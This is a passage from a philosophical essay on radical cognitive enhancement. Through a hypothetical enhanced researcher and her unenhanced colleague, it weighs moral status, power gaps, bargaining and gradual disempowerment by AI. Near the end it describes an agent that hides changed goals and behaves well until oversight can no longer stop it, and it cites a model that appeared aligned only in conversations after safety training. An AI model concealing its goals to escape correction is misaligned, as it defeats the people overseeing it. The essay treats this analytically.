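Bostrom's essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) points to the same conclusion. It argues that some lives open to beings with far greater mental capacities would be extremely good, and that becoming such a being could be good for many people. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine gradually becoming healthier, more perceptive and more intelligent and, at 170, enjoying music that surpasses Mozart as far as Mozart surpasses bad background music. People may fail to see the appeal of such a life because they lack the capacities needed to appreciate it. So when Paul finds nothing attractive in Ines's description of her afternoons, that is only weak evidence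 that they contain nothing worth wanting.

But Mill's judge has to know both pleasures, and Ines may only remember one. Most adults remember loving hide-and-seek but wouldn't choose to spend a Saturday playing it now. They have lost much of their ability to enjoy it, so their preference is a poor guide to how good the game is for a six-year-old. If the treatment left Ines unable to sit by a river for an hour without getting bored, her preference would be just as poor a guide to how good fishing is for people who can still enjoy it.

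The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they prefer. In her best-known example, your friends have all become vampires, and they say they love it and would never go back. You can't imagine what it is like, and you can't rely on their enthusiasm, because becoming vampires may have changed their tastes. They might be right that it is better, but you would have to choose between judging by your present preferences and by the ones you would have later, and neither set is neutral. Ines's praise of her new life is unreliable for the same reason.

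*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies, 2016) describes how the philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people" who have no emotions and want mainly to convert everyone else. The pod people are satisfied and glad to be rid of their feelings. Agar says that being a pod person isn't objectively bad, but that it would still be a mistake for a human to become one, even knowing that they would be pleased afterwards. He thinks many values are relative to a species. What is good for humans is good partly because of what humans are like, and it may be worth having even if a superior being would not prefer it.

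Agar applies this to activities such as chess. A radically enhanced player could win more prize money, but people can get money and glory in other ways. Other goods are specific to playing chess as humans do. Spectators can imagine themselves finding a grandmaster's moves, even if they never could, but they find it much harder to imagine this with a mind far beyond the human range.

*From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016), a master's thesis on Agar's views, calls the argument circular, because being human doesn't oblige someone to stay human. It is also unclear where humanity ends. A person with many implants could still have ordinary human genes, and an emulation of Ines would have no genes but might still love her sister.

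Davies thinks that Agar doesn't need the claim about species. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is a human way of life, but she still has a reason to resist it, because it would destroy what she cares about now. Conversely, someone who hated having emotions might lose little by becoming a pod person. The argument then depends on how important a value is to the person who holds it. This makes it more convincing for people who love their present lives, but it no longer applies to everyone, since some people would be glad to become someone else.

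Davies also doubts Agar's prediction that if one member of a couple became radically enhanced, their shared activities would bore her and the relationship would become more like one between an adult and a child. He argues that very intelligent people enjoy plenty of simple things, provided they also have something harder to do, and that a couple of unequal ability could still share food, travel, sport, sex and conversation. He accepts that the risk is real, because a radical gap would be larger than any that couples have faced, but he thinks people should weigh that risk against the benefits rather than rule out enhancement.

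His reply is plausible for evenings at home but less reassuring about decisions, because a person can enjoy dinner with someone whose opinion she no longer asks for. Ines might keep fishing with Paul every Sunday while ignoring everything he says about the foundation.

Agar's argument is also addressed mainly to people deciding whether to be enhanced, but Ines has already had the treatment. She needs a reason to protect Paul's pleasures even though she no longer shares them. Davies discusses one from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Someone who could destroy a beautiful statue to make a slightly better one has a reason not to, because the existing statue deserves to survive for its own sake and for its history. If Ines accepted this, she could think her mathematics was better than fishing and still want the river to have fish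 in it. Cohen did not think the bias always outweighs a greater good.

Without this kind of restraint, she might neglect what Paul enjoys or decide to improve him without asking. She could reason that he is missing the best things in life and would thank her after the treatment, which is the same argument the vampires could make for biting you in your sleep.

Her own judgement might not last, either. If she kept enhancing herself, in a year Ines could find the mathematics she enjoys now as dull as hide-and-seek. Agar worries that a person who always had a reason to enhance themselves further would never reach the fairly stable outlook that adults have. Davies compares this to walking along an infinitely long beach that keeps getting slightly better. Most people would eventually choose a spot and sit down, even though they knew the choice was arbitrary. Ines could reasonably stop enhancing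 herself in the same way, but that wouldn't make her a final judge of pleasures, because someone more enhanced would think as little of her pleasures as she does of Paul's.

### Whether a being could count for more than a person

Ines might come to rank not only pleasures and plans but also the people who have them. A being has *moral status* to the degree that its interests count morally for its own sake. Most people think that a sheep has some moral status, since it is wrong to torture one for fun, but that a person has more. If greater mental capacities explain this difference, a radically enhanced agent might have a higher status still.

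This would not mean the agent was morally better. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) distinguishes making someone behave better from giving someone a stronger claim to good treatment. Ines could gain the stronger claim without becoming any kinder.

In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues against a higher moral status for enhanced people. He treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and take part in holding one another accountable for it is a person, and doing this better makes no difference to their status. The right to vote works similarly, since a citizen who has studied politics for forty years gets no more votes than one who has just turned 18. People already differ widely in how well they reason, and few would accept that the best reasoners have a stronger right to life. On Buchanan's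 view, more reasoning ability would make Ines, in words that Agar quotes, "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

Agar answers that a threshold can have another one above it. His example is a language school with beginners', intermediate and advanced classes. Two students can differ noticeably in their Spanish and still belong in the intermediate class, but a student who improves enough will move up. All existing people might likewise belong in one class because the differences between them are small compared with those that enhancement could produce.

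Buchanan's remaining challenge is that nobody can say what a higher threshold would consist of. Agar replies that people couldn't properly describe a threshold that required a mental capacity they lack. He thinks they should ask what sincere, far more intelligent beings would conclude and defer to them, as a weak mathematics student accepts that 0.999… equals 1 even though it seems absurd. He expects such beings to recognize a higher status, because there are at least three levels already (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and the range of possible minds above ours is unlimited.

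Neither step is very strong. There are only three examples, and they come from a list that persons drew up with themselves at the top. The same reasoning would lead us to expect a fifth level and a sixth, so no being could be confident that it had the highest status. It makes sense for students to defer to mathematicians about decimals partly because mathematicians gain nothing from being believed. Ines would gain a great deal if Paul believed that she counted for more than he does, and he has no reliable way to check whether she is sincere.

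McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, shows more clearly what a higher status would involve. Few people believe without exception that a person must never be sacrificed for others, though most say so. McMahan supposes that it would be permissible to kill one innocent person if nothing else could save about a thousand others from murder. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Perhaps it would be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person would be permissible only to save 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

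McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our existing capacities would not be enough to give a being higher moral status than ours. But improvements can combine to produce something new, as human self-consciousness presumably developed from simpler capacities in animals. A supra-person might, for instance, directly experience another being's pain while reflecting on it from its own point of view, which would arguably be a better basis for moral judgement than empathy. McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea that the only threshold of moral status lies just below human beings "too congenial to be true".

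Part of the appeal of McMahan's example may come from how much supra-persons would lose by dying, rather than from their status. He assumes that they would live longer and be capable of much greater wellbeing than we are. Many people would rescue a girl of nine before a man of ninety for a similar reason, without thinking that the man matters less. Equal status would therefore not fully protect Paul. If Ines could expect another thousand years of intense happiness, her interests might outweigh his in many conflicts even if she counted every interest fairly.

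Agar thinks that a higher status would affect much more than rare emergencies. People kill monkeys in experiments to find treatments for human diseases, but they don't kill one person to give large benefits to others. Agar calls cases where a sacrifice would produce a great benefit "supreme opportunities", and he considers two explanations for why persons are exempt from being sacrificed in them. One is that persons can reason about what to do, in which case they would stay exempt if superior beings arrived. The other is that nobody involved has a higher status, in which case they would lose the exemption as soon as somebody did. He prefers the second explanation because higher beings seem entitled to use lower ones in every other case, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or test drugs on monkeys.

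Agar assumes that the superior beings would always treat people as morality requires. So on his account, Ines could sacrifice Paul in a medical experiment without becoming selfish or cruel or changing her final goals. He doesn't expect people to get enough in return, since doctors don't put a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient on the waiting list. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings.

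Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds an inconsistency in this comparison. Agar's superior beings never mistreat anyone, but people often mistreat animals. Agar should therefore compare the position of ordinary people with that of animals in a world where humans treated animals only in justified ways. If morality required people to compensate generously the animals they harmed, animals in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed.

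Douglas also argues that creating superior beings could be right even if it made ordinary people worse off. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add humans to a world that contains only animals. The animals would suffer, but many human lives would be rich and fulfilling. It isn't obvious that the observer should leave the world as it is. People who became superior beings through enhancement would also benefit. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, likewise rejects Buchanan's response to the objection and looks for a different one.

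These replies may justify Ines's treatment, but they offer Paul little comfort, because even if they are right, his loss could be real and someone else's gain could outweigh it. It also hardly matters to Paul whether a higher status exists, since Ines only has to believe that she has one.

### The comparison with animals

Agar's predictions rely heavily on a comparison with how people treat animals. The comparison works best if people rank animals below themselves because animals have simpler minds, since an agent with a far better mind could then rank people below itself for the same reason. If people favour their own species whatever its abilities, the comparison supports a different prediction.

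Psychologists have tested both explanations. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people generally show more moral concern for beings they regard as more intelligent, which supports Agar. *Speciesism in everyday language* summarizes experiments by Caviola and colleagues in which participants were more reluctant to sacrifice one human to save several humans than to sacrifice one dog, chimpanzee or pig to save several of the same kind. But this result fits either explanation, since humans differ from these animals in both intelligence and species.

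In *Humans First* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues separated species from mental capacity by describing animals whose mental capacities equalled or exceeded those of the humans in the same choice. Most participants still prioritized the humans, mainly because of their species. All else being equal, participants gave more weight to an individual with greater mental capacity, but they thought mental capacity mattered more for animals than for humans.

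People also treat some animals much better than others for reasons unrelated to intelligence. As *Speciesism in everyday language* notes, many owners treat their dog or cat almost as a person, while most people accept harm to animals raised for food. Pigs are probably about as intelligent as dogs, but dogs fare better because people know them individually.

If Ines judged others as most people do, these results would favour Paul. She would see him as one of her own kind and as an old friend, and the gap in intelligence would matter much less than Agar expects. People usually think it is wrong to sacrifice a human being with a severe cognitive disability for someone else's benefit, even when some animals have greater mental abilities than that person.

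That protection depends on whom she counts as her own kind. Many participants in *Humans First* thought every being should prioritize members of its own species. If a hundred radically enhanced people came to regard themselves as a new species, then by the same principle they should put one another first. An emulated Ines might feel closer to other emulations. An AI system would never have been human, though it might have learned to put humans first from its human-written training text.

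Reflection could also remove the protection. Many philosophers regard favouring one's own species as a prejudice, and Ines might come to agree, perhaps through a debunking argument like the one Dale and Saad describe. If she stopped favouring humans but still gave more weight to better minds, Paul would lose his main advantage, being human, while his main disadvantage, lower intelligence, remained. He would do much better if she also decided that intelligence doesn't affect how much a being's suffering matters.

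In the experiments, people answered questions about imaginary choices, and all of them belonged to the most intelligent species they knew of. None had ever been one of the animals, so we don't know how that experience would affect their answers.

### Kindness and commitment

Paul might not be safe even if Ines cared about everyone equally, including him. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post from 2026, proposes making carefully chosen people superintelligent by connecting their brains to computers. It predicts that they would keep their values stable because they would understand their own minds much better than people do now. The post suggests looking for candidates who show empathy and have long helped others. A commenter objects that this list omits a central quality, a record of keeping promises when doing so required sacrifice and they could expect no reward.

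The reader worries that kindness without a commitment to particular people could easily turn into a utilitarian wish for as much wellbeing as possible. Existing people are not an efficient way to produce wellbeing. Suppose the resources that support a million villagers for a year could instead run a billion happy emulations. If Ines's kindness extends to every possible being and she counts each one equally, she should prefer the emulations by a thousand to one. She could do so without disliking the villagers or thinking they have a lower status, because the matter and energy that keep them alive would have better uses.

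A commitment to particular people still holds when the same resources could help more people. A mother who has promised to look after her two children keeps that promise even if she could adopt four others for the same money. If Ines had committed herself to the people who existed before her treatment, the billion emulations might still be worth creating, but not if creating them harmed the villagers.

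The reader compares such a commitment to staying in love with a partner for many years while both people change. The comparison also shows two difficulties. Couples usually grow together, but an enhanced agent would grow alone. It would also have to keep caring about people who could no longer be its intellectual partners or help with its work, when it might have few self-interested reasons to consider them.

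A commitment without kindness could also go badly. Ines could keep a promise to look after Paul by giving him a warm room, three meals a day and no influence over anything. To interpret the promise as he meant it, she would have to care how his life went from his own point of view. She would also have to decide whether it covered children born after she made it. So Paul would want her to be kind in how she keeps the promise, and also bound by it, so that she could not abandon the people it covers even out of kindness.

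In reply, *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* accepts that a good deal of what humanity would have wanted could be lost under a superintelligence guided only by kindness. But the paper argues that such an agent probably wouldn't kill people to reuse their atoms. An agent that wanted only to maximize pleasure might do so, but killing people isn't kind to most of them. The point about killing is fair, though a kind agent could still let existing people live out their lives in comfort while giving the whole future to someone else.

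The author still expects better self-understanding to make values more stable, but agrees that commitment matters and admits having no principled way to select for it. The reply names only Yudkowsky as someone who has shown such commitment and would be a good starting point.

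## How a gap in power changes the reasons to cooperate

Before the treatment, Ines needed Paul to keep the accounts and visit the donors, and he could have resigned if she had treated him badly. Now she can do his work in a few minutes a day, so he has to rely on her kindness or her promises. This affects him even if her values stay exactly the same, because her need for him was part of why she was a good colleague.

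### Rough equality

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), begins his account of why people accept laws by claiming that people are roughly equal. He argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. He thinks people are even more equal in mind, since practical wisdom comes from experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. As further evidence, he points out that nearly everyone is satisfied with their own share of wisdom.

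Radical enhancement would make the claim about minds false, because Ines might learn more in an afternoon than Paul does in a year. The claim about bodies would stay true for longer if she still had to eat and sleep, but it would not apply to an AI system running on computers in several countries.

In Hobbes's account, equality makes people enemies when they want the same thing, because each has a fair hope of getting it. Each then has a reason to strike first. They make peace because nobody is strong enough to be safe without it. Each gives up the liberty to take whatever they like if the others do the same, and they keep the agreement because they fear the consequences of breaking it. Ines has little to fear from Paul, so fear gives her little reason to make an agreement or keep one.

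A large gap also removes one cause of conflict, since Ines doesn't need to attack Paul before he attacks her. On Hobbes's account, the most dangerous time might be soon after the treatment, when Ines and her peers can see that she will shortly be too powerful for them to stop, but they can still stop her.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that rules about property and promises exist because they are useful, and asks when they would stop being useful. In one case, we live among creatures that can reason but are too weak in body and mind ever to make us "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would require nothing of us. They would have no right to property and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. *Hume on Resentment*,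 a commentary on the passage, points out that such creatures could still obey orders, hand over their belongings and resent their position. It interprets Hume as restricting true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape its rules.

Someone who believes that Paul has a right to his house, however weak he is, can reject this as an account of justice and still find it a worrying prediction. Hume says that people already treat animals this way, and that Europeans thought themselves so superior to the native peoples of America that they abandoned justice, and even humanity, towards them. The second example suggests that the strong can abandon justice merely because they believe there is a gap, and that the gentleness Hume expected to remain may disappear too.

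### What Paul's resignation would cost

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much depends on whether Ines needs Paul. Suppose that every month each of them can cooperate or cheat, for instance by using the foundation's staff for private projects. Ines gets $R=3$ in a month when both cooperate and $T=5$ in a month when only she cheats. If she ever cheats, Paul never works with her again, and from then on she gets $P$ a month. Her discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much next month matters to her compared with this one. Cooperating is at least as good for her as cheating if

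$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ T+\frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \gamma\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

Enhancement raises $P$, because Ines manages better without him.

| What Ines gets alone ($P$) | What she loses each month if Paul leaves ($R-P$) | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | about 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, which is out of reach |

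If her discount factor is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 to her in total. Cheating is worth 14 when $P$ is 1, but 30.2 when $P$ is 2.8. So she now cheats, although she wants the same things as before and is just as patient. When $P$ is 3, she does as well alone as with Paul, so his resentment does her no harm.

These figures assume that Paul always notices when she cheats. If he catches her only one time in ten, the discount factor she needs when $P$ is 1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, the same as if she barely needed him. An agent whose reasoning Paul can't follow might easily be caught even less often.

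Intelligence could also make Ines more patient. In the experiments by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, more intelligent groups cooperated more when they had to weigh a gain now against a loss later. With a discount factor of 0.95, Ines would still cooperate when $P$ is 2.8. But when $P$ is 3, she loses nothing later by defecting, so no amount of patience would give her a reason to cooperate.

Other people can also help Paul. If the donors would leave on hearing that Ines had cheated him, she would get less without him, so cheating would be less attractive. Hobbes made a similar point when he said that the weak can join forces. The risk of losing donors protects Paul for as long as Ines needs them.

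### Dividing the gains

Paul could keep his job and still lose most of his share. Suppose that he and Ines have 100 units to divide, that each wants as much as possible for themselves, and that every unit is worth the same to them. If they can't agree, each gets a fallback payoff, $d_I$ for Ines and $d_P$ for Paul. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that reasonable bargainers would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over these fallbacks. Here this means that each gets their fallback plus half of what is left, so Ines gets

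$$d_I+\frac{100-d_I-d_P}{2}.$$

Ines and Paul can get 100 units by cooperating. If each could get 20 alone, they divide the remaining 60 equally and get 50 each. If Ines could get 90 alone and Paul nothing, only 10 units depend on their agreement, so she gets 95 and he gets 5. By Nash's standard this split isn't unfair to Paul, since each of them gets 5 units more than they would have without the agreement. If Paul could get 10 alone, they would have no reason to bargain, because they could get the same 100 units without cooperating.

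Paul might not end up poorer than before, because enhancement could also create more to divide. If there were 1,000 units and Ines could get 900 of them alone, he would receive 50, the same as before her treatment. His income then depends more on how much of the new wealth requires his help than on their total wealth.

### Trade and wages

According to the principle of *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817, two people can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour Ines can do 1,000 soil analyses or write 10 letters to donors, while Paul can do one analysis or write two letters. In the time it takes each of them to write a letter, Ines could do 100 analyses, but Paul could do only half of one. Both gain if Paul writes letters for Ines and she does between half an analysis and 100 analyses for him in return for each letter.

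That range is wide because Ines's time is scarce. If she were an emulation, someone could run another copy of her. Suppose a copy costs 50 cents an hour and writes 10 letters an hour, or 5 cents a letter. Nobody would then pay Paul more than 5 cents a letter, and since he writes two an hour, he would earn at most 10 cents an hour. The principle would still be true and he might still find work, but he couldn't live on the wage. Something like this happened to working horses when farmers bought tractors. A horse could still pull a plough, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

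Trade also takes effort. If Ines needed six minutes to explain to Paul what a letter should say, she might as well write it herself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple model in which AI systems take over people's tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI takes over the last tasks. The model only illustrates a possibility, but it means a few good years for human workers would be poor evidence that their wages were safe. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing could become more expensive just as wages fell.

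### Law instead of shared values

Paul could manage without a wage if he had savings and nobody took them. The economist Robin Hanson made this hope central to *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argues that people should worry less about whether future robots, which for him include AI systems, have the right values than about whether robots and people accept the same law. Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for people they know and like, low prices and protection from theft, rather than studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, we will be like these retirees. We will have few skills to sell, but in such a rich world our savings should pay for a comfortable life.

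Law also helps Paul because he can check whether Ines obeys it. He can find out whether she spent the endowment without the second signature the rules require, but he can't tell whether her soil research shows concern for the blind.

However, a law needs someone able to enforce it. Hobbes says there is no law where there is no power over everyone. A commenter on Hanson's post accepts most of his conclusion but objects that the law would have to include effective ways to prevent centralized power. Kulveit and colleagues also cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the possibility that people would become too weak to preserve their property rights.

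Hanson's hope depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with us. Robots that relied on that law to protect their own property would presumably be reluctant to make exceptions to it. If Ines is the only enhanced agent, no such society of equals restrains her. A hundred enhanced people would probably want courts, but they could write a law that protected only themselves. The Europeans in Hume's example had property law at home while they took land in America.

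The comparison with pensioners also leaves out that younger people respect pensions partly because they expect to be old one day. Ines doesn't expect to become unenhanced again. Paul would be safer if agents differed in ability by many small steps, because almost everyone would then have someone above them, and any cutoff that excluded Paul would worry the agents just above it.

### Institutions that depend on people

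The courts that protect Paul's savings are institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why institutions serve people at all. They write about AI, but their argument could apply equally to a large population of emulations. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending.

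A government can't function without the cooperation of taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate them and give them a say. Soldiers, for example, may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did the work and generated the tax revenue, the government would lose much of this reason. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway is rich in oil and still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Good institutions may last, at least for a while, after the need that helped produce them is gone.

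This can happen without anyone plotting against people, because companies that replace their managers with AI systems may outcompete those that don't. The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough critical notes on the paper, agrees that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear once AI did the work. The economist Tyler Cowen is much more sceptical in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), where he asks when people were ever in control. He argues that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite against anyone but extreme criminals, because people don't collude enough. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and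 America should collude against humans either.

He is right that the powerless individual usually does fairly well. But the rules that protect one person also protect the neighbours, who might otherwise worry about being next. Whole groups with little power have often done much worse, as Hume's examples show. This can happen without collusion, since rival companies can all dismiss their workers without speaking to one another.

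Some critics think that faithful AI assistants would solve the problem. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, one participant imagines AI as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, that makes everyone who has it more capable. A co-author of the paper replies that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail when their clients need to act together. The co-author describes monkeys that live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some have honest human advocates, but people who work for themselves grow richer faster. Eventually even monkeys with index funds have to sell the forest, and then the rent bankrupts them. The co-author is unsure, and says that much depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent.

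Owning things may not be enough to keep control of them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of kings in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but many of their successors became figureheads with only a small part of their countries' wealth. The example doesn't entirely support pessimism, because Europe's remaining monarchs live very comfortably. Paul might accept such a retirement for himself, but he would no longer have any say in what happened to the foundation's patients.

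*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did much of the work, wages might stay in the rising phase of Kulveit and colleagues' model, and governments would still need their citizens.

### If Ines cares about Paul

So far, Ines has valued Paul only for what he does for her. Suppose instead that she also cares about him for his own sake, and counts each unit he receives as worth a quarter of one of her own. In the repeated game, let Paul get 3 in a month when both cooperate, 0 when she cheats him, and 1 after he leaves. Take the worst case, in which Ines gets 3 a month without him. Cooperation is now worth $3+\tfrac14\times 3=3.75$ a month to her, cheating is still worth 5, and the months after he leaves are worth $3+\tfrac14\times 1=3.25$. The discount factor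 she needs is

$$\frac{5-3.75}{5-3.25}\approx 0.71.$$

If she has no concern for Paul, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. But a fairly modest concern for him is enough to restore it, even though she gains nothing from cooperating.

If every unit is worth the same, the same concern doesn't change how Ines would like to divide the 100 units, because she would still rather have each one herself. But a rich person usually gets less from an extra unit than a poor person does. If the value of a share grows with its logarithm, Ines would keep 80 units and give Paul 20, four times what he got by bargaining. She could also pay for his food when his letters weren't worth 10 cents an hour, as some owners keep horses that no longer work.

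Ines has to care about Paul, and not only about the goal they share. If she cared only about river blindness, she would have no reason to cheat him over the patients, but she might well dismiss him and spend his salary on treatment. Paul might even have to agree with that decision if he has always meant what he said about blindness.

Hume thought that people who cared about each other as much as about themselves would have no use for property or promises, and that close families come near to this. If Ines and Paul cared about each other a quarter as much as about themselves, they would still disagree about many things, and he would still have no way to make her listen. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that in a tolerable future people might live like housecats, among far more powerful creatures that mostly look after them. Cats do well because their owners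 are fond of them, but the owners decide whether the cats can go outside or have kittens.

Competition could also make it harder for Ines to help Paul. If she has rivals as capable as she is, they can use their resources to grow stronger while she uses hers on him. She may then have to choose between him and her own position, much as competing equals may have to give up goals that take resources away from competing. If she has no rivals, she can easily help him, but nobody can force her to.

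## Selfish and misaligned enhancement: the risks and the proposed safeguards

Ines could harm Paul and the foundation's patients while keeping her original goals, or because her treatment gave her new ones. The signs of trouble would differ in the two cases and appear at different times, so Paul needs to know what to look for before he can choose a safeguard.

### When the goals stay the same

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, gave an early warning about selfish enhancement in a slide headed *Should Humans Become Super-intelligent Machines?* He expected people to want to move their minds into machines to live indefinitely and become superintelligent, and he thought this dangerous because "humans have selfish values". He also noted that the highest human IQ is only about twice the average, while the largest computers are about 100,000 times as powerful as the average computer.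 Minds running on computers could therefore be much less equal than people have ever been.

Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, describes how selfish enhancement could end badly. A few people are already nearly a million times richer than average. If they bought proportionally better minds, used them to make more money and never died, they could eventually own almost everything. This could happen without anyone becoming greedier, because rich people today already want more money but are limited by death and by rivals who are about as intelligent as they are.

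The early stages might not look alarming. Suppose an enhanced investor starts with one millionth as much as everyone else owns together, and her wealth grows by 12 per cent a year while theirs grows by 4 per cent (both figures are invented). After $t$ years, she owns

$$10^{-6}\times\left(\frac{1.12}{1.04}\right)^{t}$$

times as much as everyone else. She catches up with them after about 186 years, but after 93 years she still has only a thousandth as much as they do. With an ordinary lifespan, she would be dead by then.

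Paul would find nothing wrong if he examined Ines's values, so he should watch whether the checks on her weaken instead. In the first few months she might take over the accounts because she is quicker, and the second signature on large payments might become a formality. Both changes would save time, and that might be all she intended. The harm would come later, perhaps years later, when the foundation had to choose between something she wanted and something the patients needed, and Paul could no longer stop her.

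Peers could also lose their rights gradually. Hibbard expects the most intelligent minds to leave ordinary people out of important decisions, as adults leave out children, because ordinary people couldn't follow the discussion. He thinks legal rights would come to depend on intelligence, since the law already treats children and people with serious mental impairments differently. Some of this treatment protects people, but he also mentions the forced sterilization of people with intellectual disabilities in the first half of the twentieth century.

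### When the goals move

Misaligned enhancement might be easiest to notice early. Suppose the treatment accidentally makes Ines care a little less about individual patients, much as dopamine drugs can change what people crave. She doesn't know this has happened, so she has no reason to hide it. She leaves patients' letters unanswered and prefers an elegant project to one that would treat more people. Paul could notice this even if he understood none of her research.

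After a few more treatments, Ines understands herself well enough to see that she has changed. If she sees the change as damage, she will ask her doctors to reverse it. But if she now judges by her new goals, she will want to protect those instead. She would then have a good reason to start answering the letters again until nobody could stop her treatment. Paul might feel relieved when he should be worried, and he would see the old signs return only when she no longer needed his consent.

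If worrying behaviour stops, Paul should ask what made it stop. After safety training, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model appeared aligned only in conversations. Paul might also get no early warning if Ines's goals changed only after she had become good at hiding things.

### Who would enhance first

The first people to take a treatment like Ines's may not be typical. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to think human enhancement might make an AI disaster more likely. He deliberately looked for arguments against his own view and doesn't believe many of them as stated. Several concern who would be enhanced first.

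People who take an unproven treatment have usually ignored good reasons to wait, so they may be more reckless, selfish or overconfident than average. Parents who choose enhancement for their children may be unusually keen to enlist them in a cause. If 5 in 100 people were reckless, and they were ten times as likely as anyone else to take the treatment early, about a third of the first users would be reckless. A ban could make this worse, since only people willing to break the law would take the treatment. Benson-Tilsen adds that persecution could make enhanced people as antisocial as their critics feared.

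A large early group might also form a close community. Its members would tend to make the same mistakes and overlook each other's faults, and the rest of society might trust them too much.

Society would find such people hard to guide. Adults normally teach children values, help them find friends, notice when they lie and punish them when they do harm. All of this works less well with a child much cleverer than any of the adults. A very intelligent teenager might also decide that the world was run badly enough to justify reckless changes.

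Benson-Tilsen suggests that unenhanced people might also give up their old values or adopt new ones if they stopped believing they had any say in the future. Ines's and Paul's values could then diverge because Paul's had changed, and examining Ines would not reveal this.

Benson-Tilsen also worries that raising IQ makes people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. According to Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?*, the philosopher Mark Walker similarly fears brilliant physicists who are pig-headed and detached from other people, and would want to enhance self-reflection and modesty too. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post observes that wisdom has no equivalent of an IQ test, which makes it hard to raise wisdom on purpose.

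### Greater ability without better morals

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could endanger humanity as a whole by speeding up scientific progress. They reasoned that it is easier to do great harm than great good, that scientific progress lets smaller and smaller groups kill millions of people, and that a large population will always include a few people who want to. They therefore considered faster progress bad in one respect until people can also improve themselves morally. They concluded that if safe and effective moral enhancement ever existed, it should be compulsory.

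Their argument depends on the few worst people rather than on typical ones. If $N$ people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance $p$ of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year (an invented figure). With 1,000 such people, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent a year, but with a million it is about 63 per cent. Moral enhancement that halved each person's chance would only reduce the 63 per cent to about 39 per cent.

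Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, denies that harming people is easier than helping them. He compares a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped to overpower a man trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that Schuringa could save so many people only because someone had put them in danger, whereas almost any driver could kill several people on an ordinary day by steering into a crowd. They are right, because staying alive depends on many conditions and a killer has to interfere with only one of them.

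Some of Harris's other objections are stronger. Incompetent people can cause disasters too, and making them kinder would not help. Delaying cognitive enhancement would also lead to deaths that faster medical research could have prevented. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never recommended such a delay and want research on both kinds of enhancement. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that moral enhancement may itself depend on the scientific progress that worries them.

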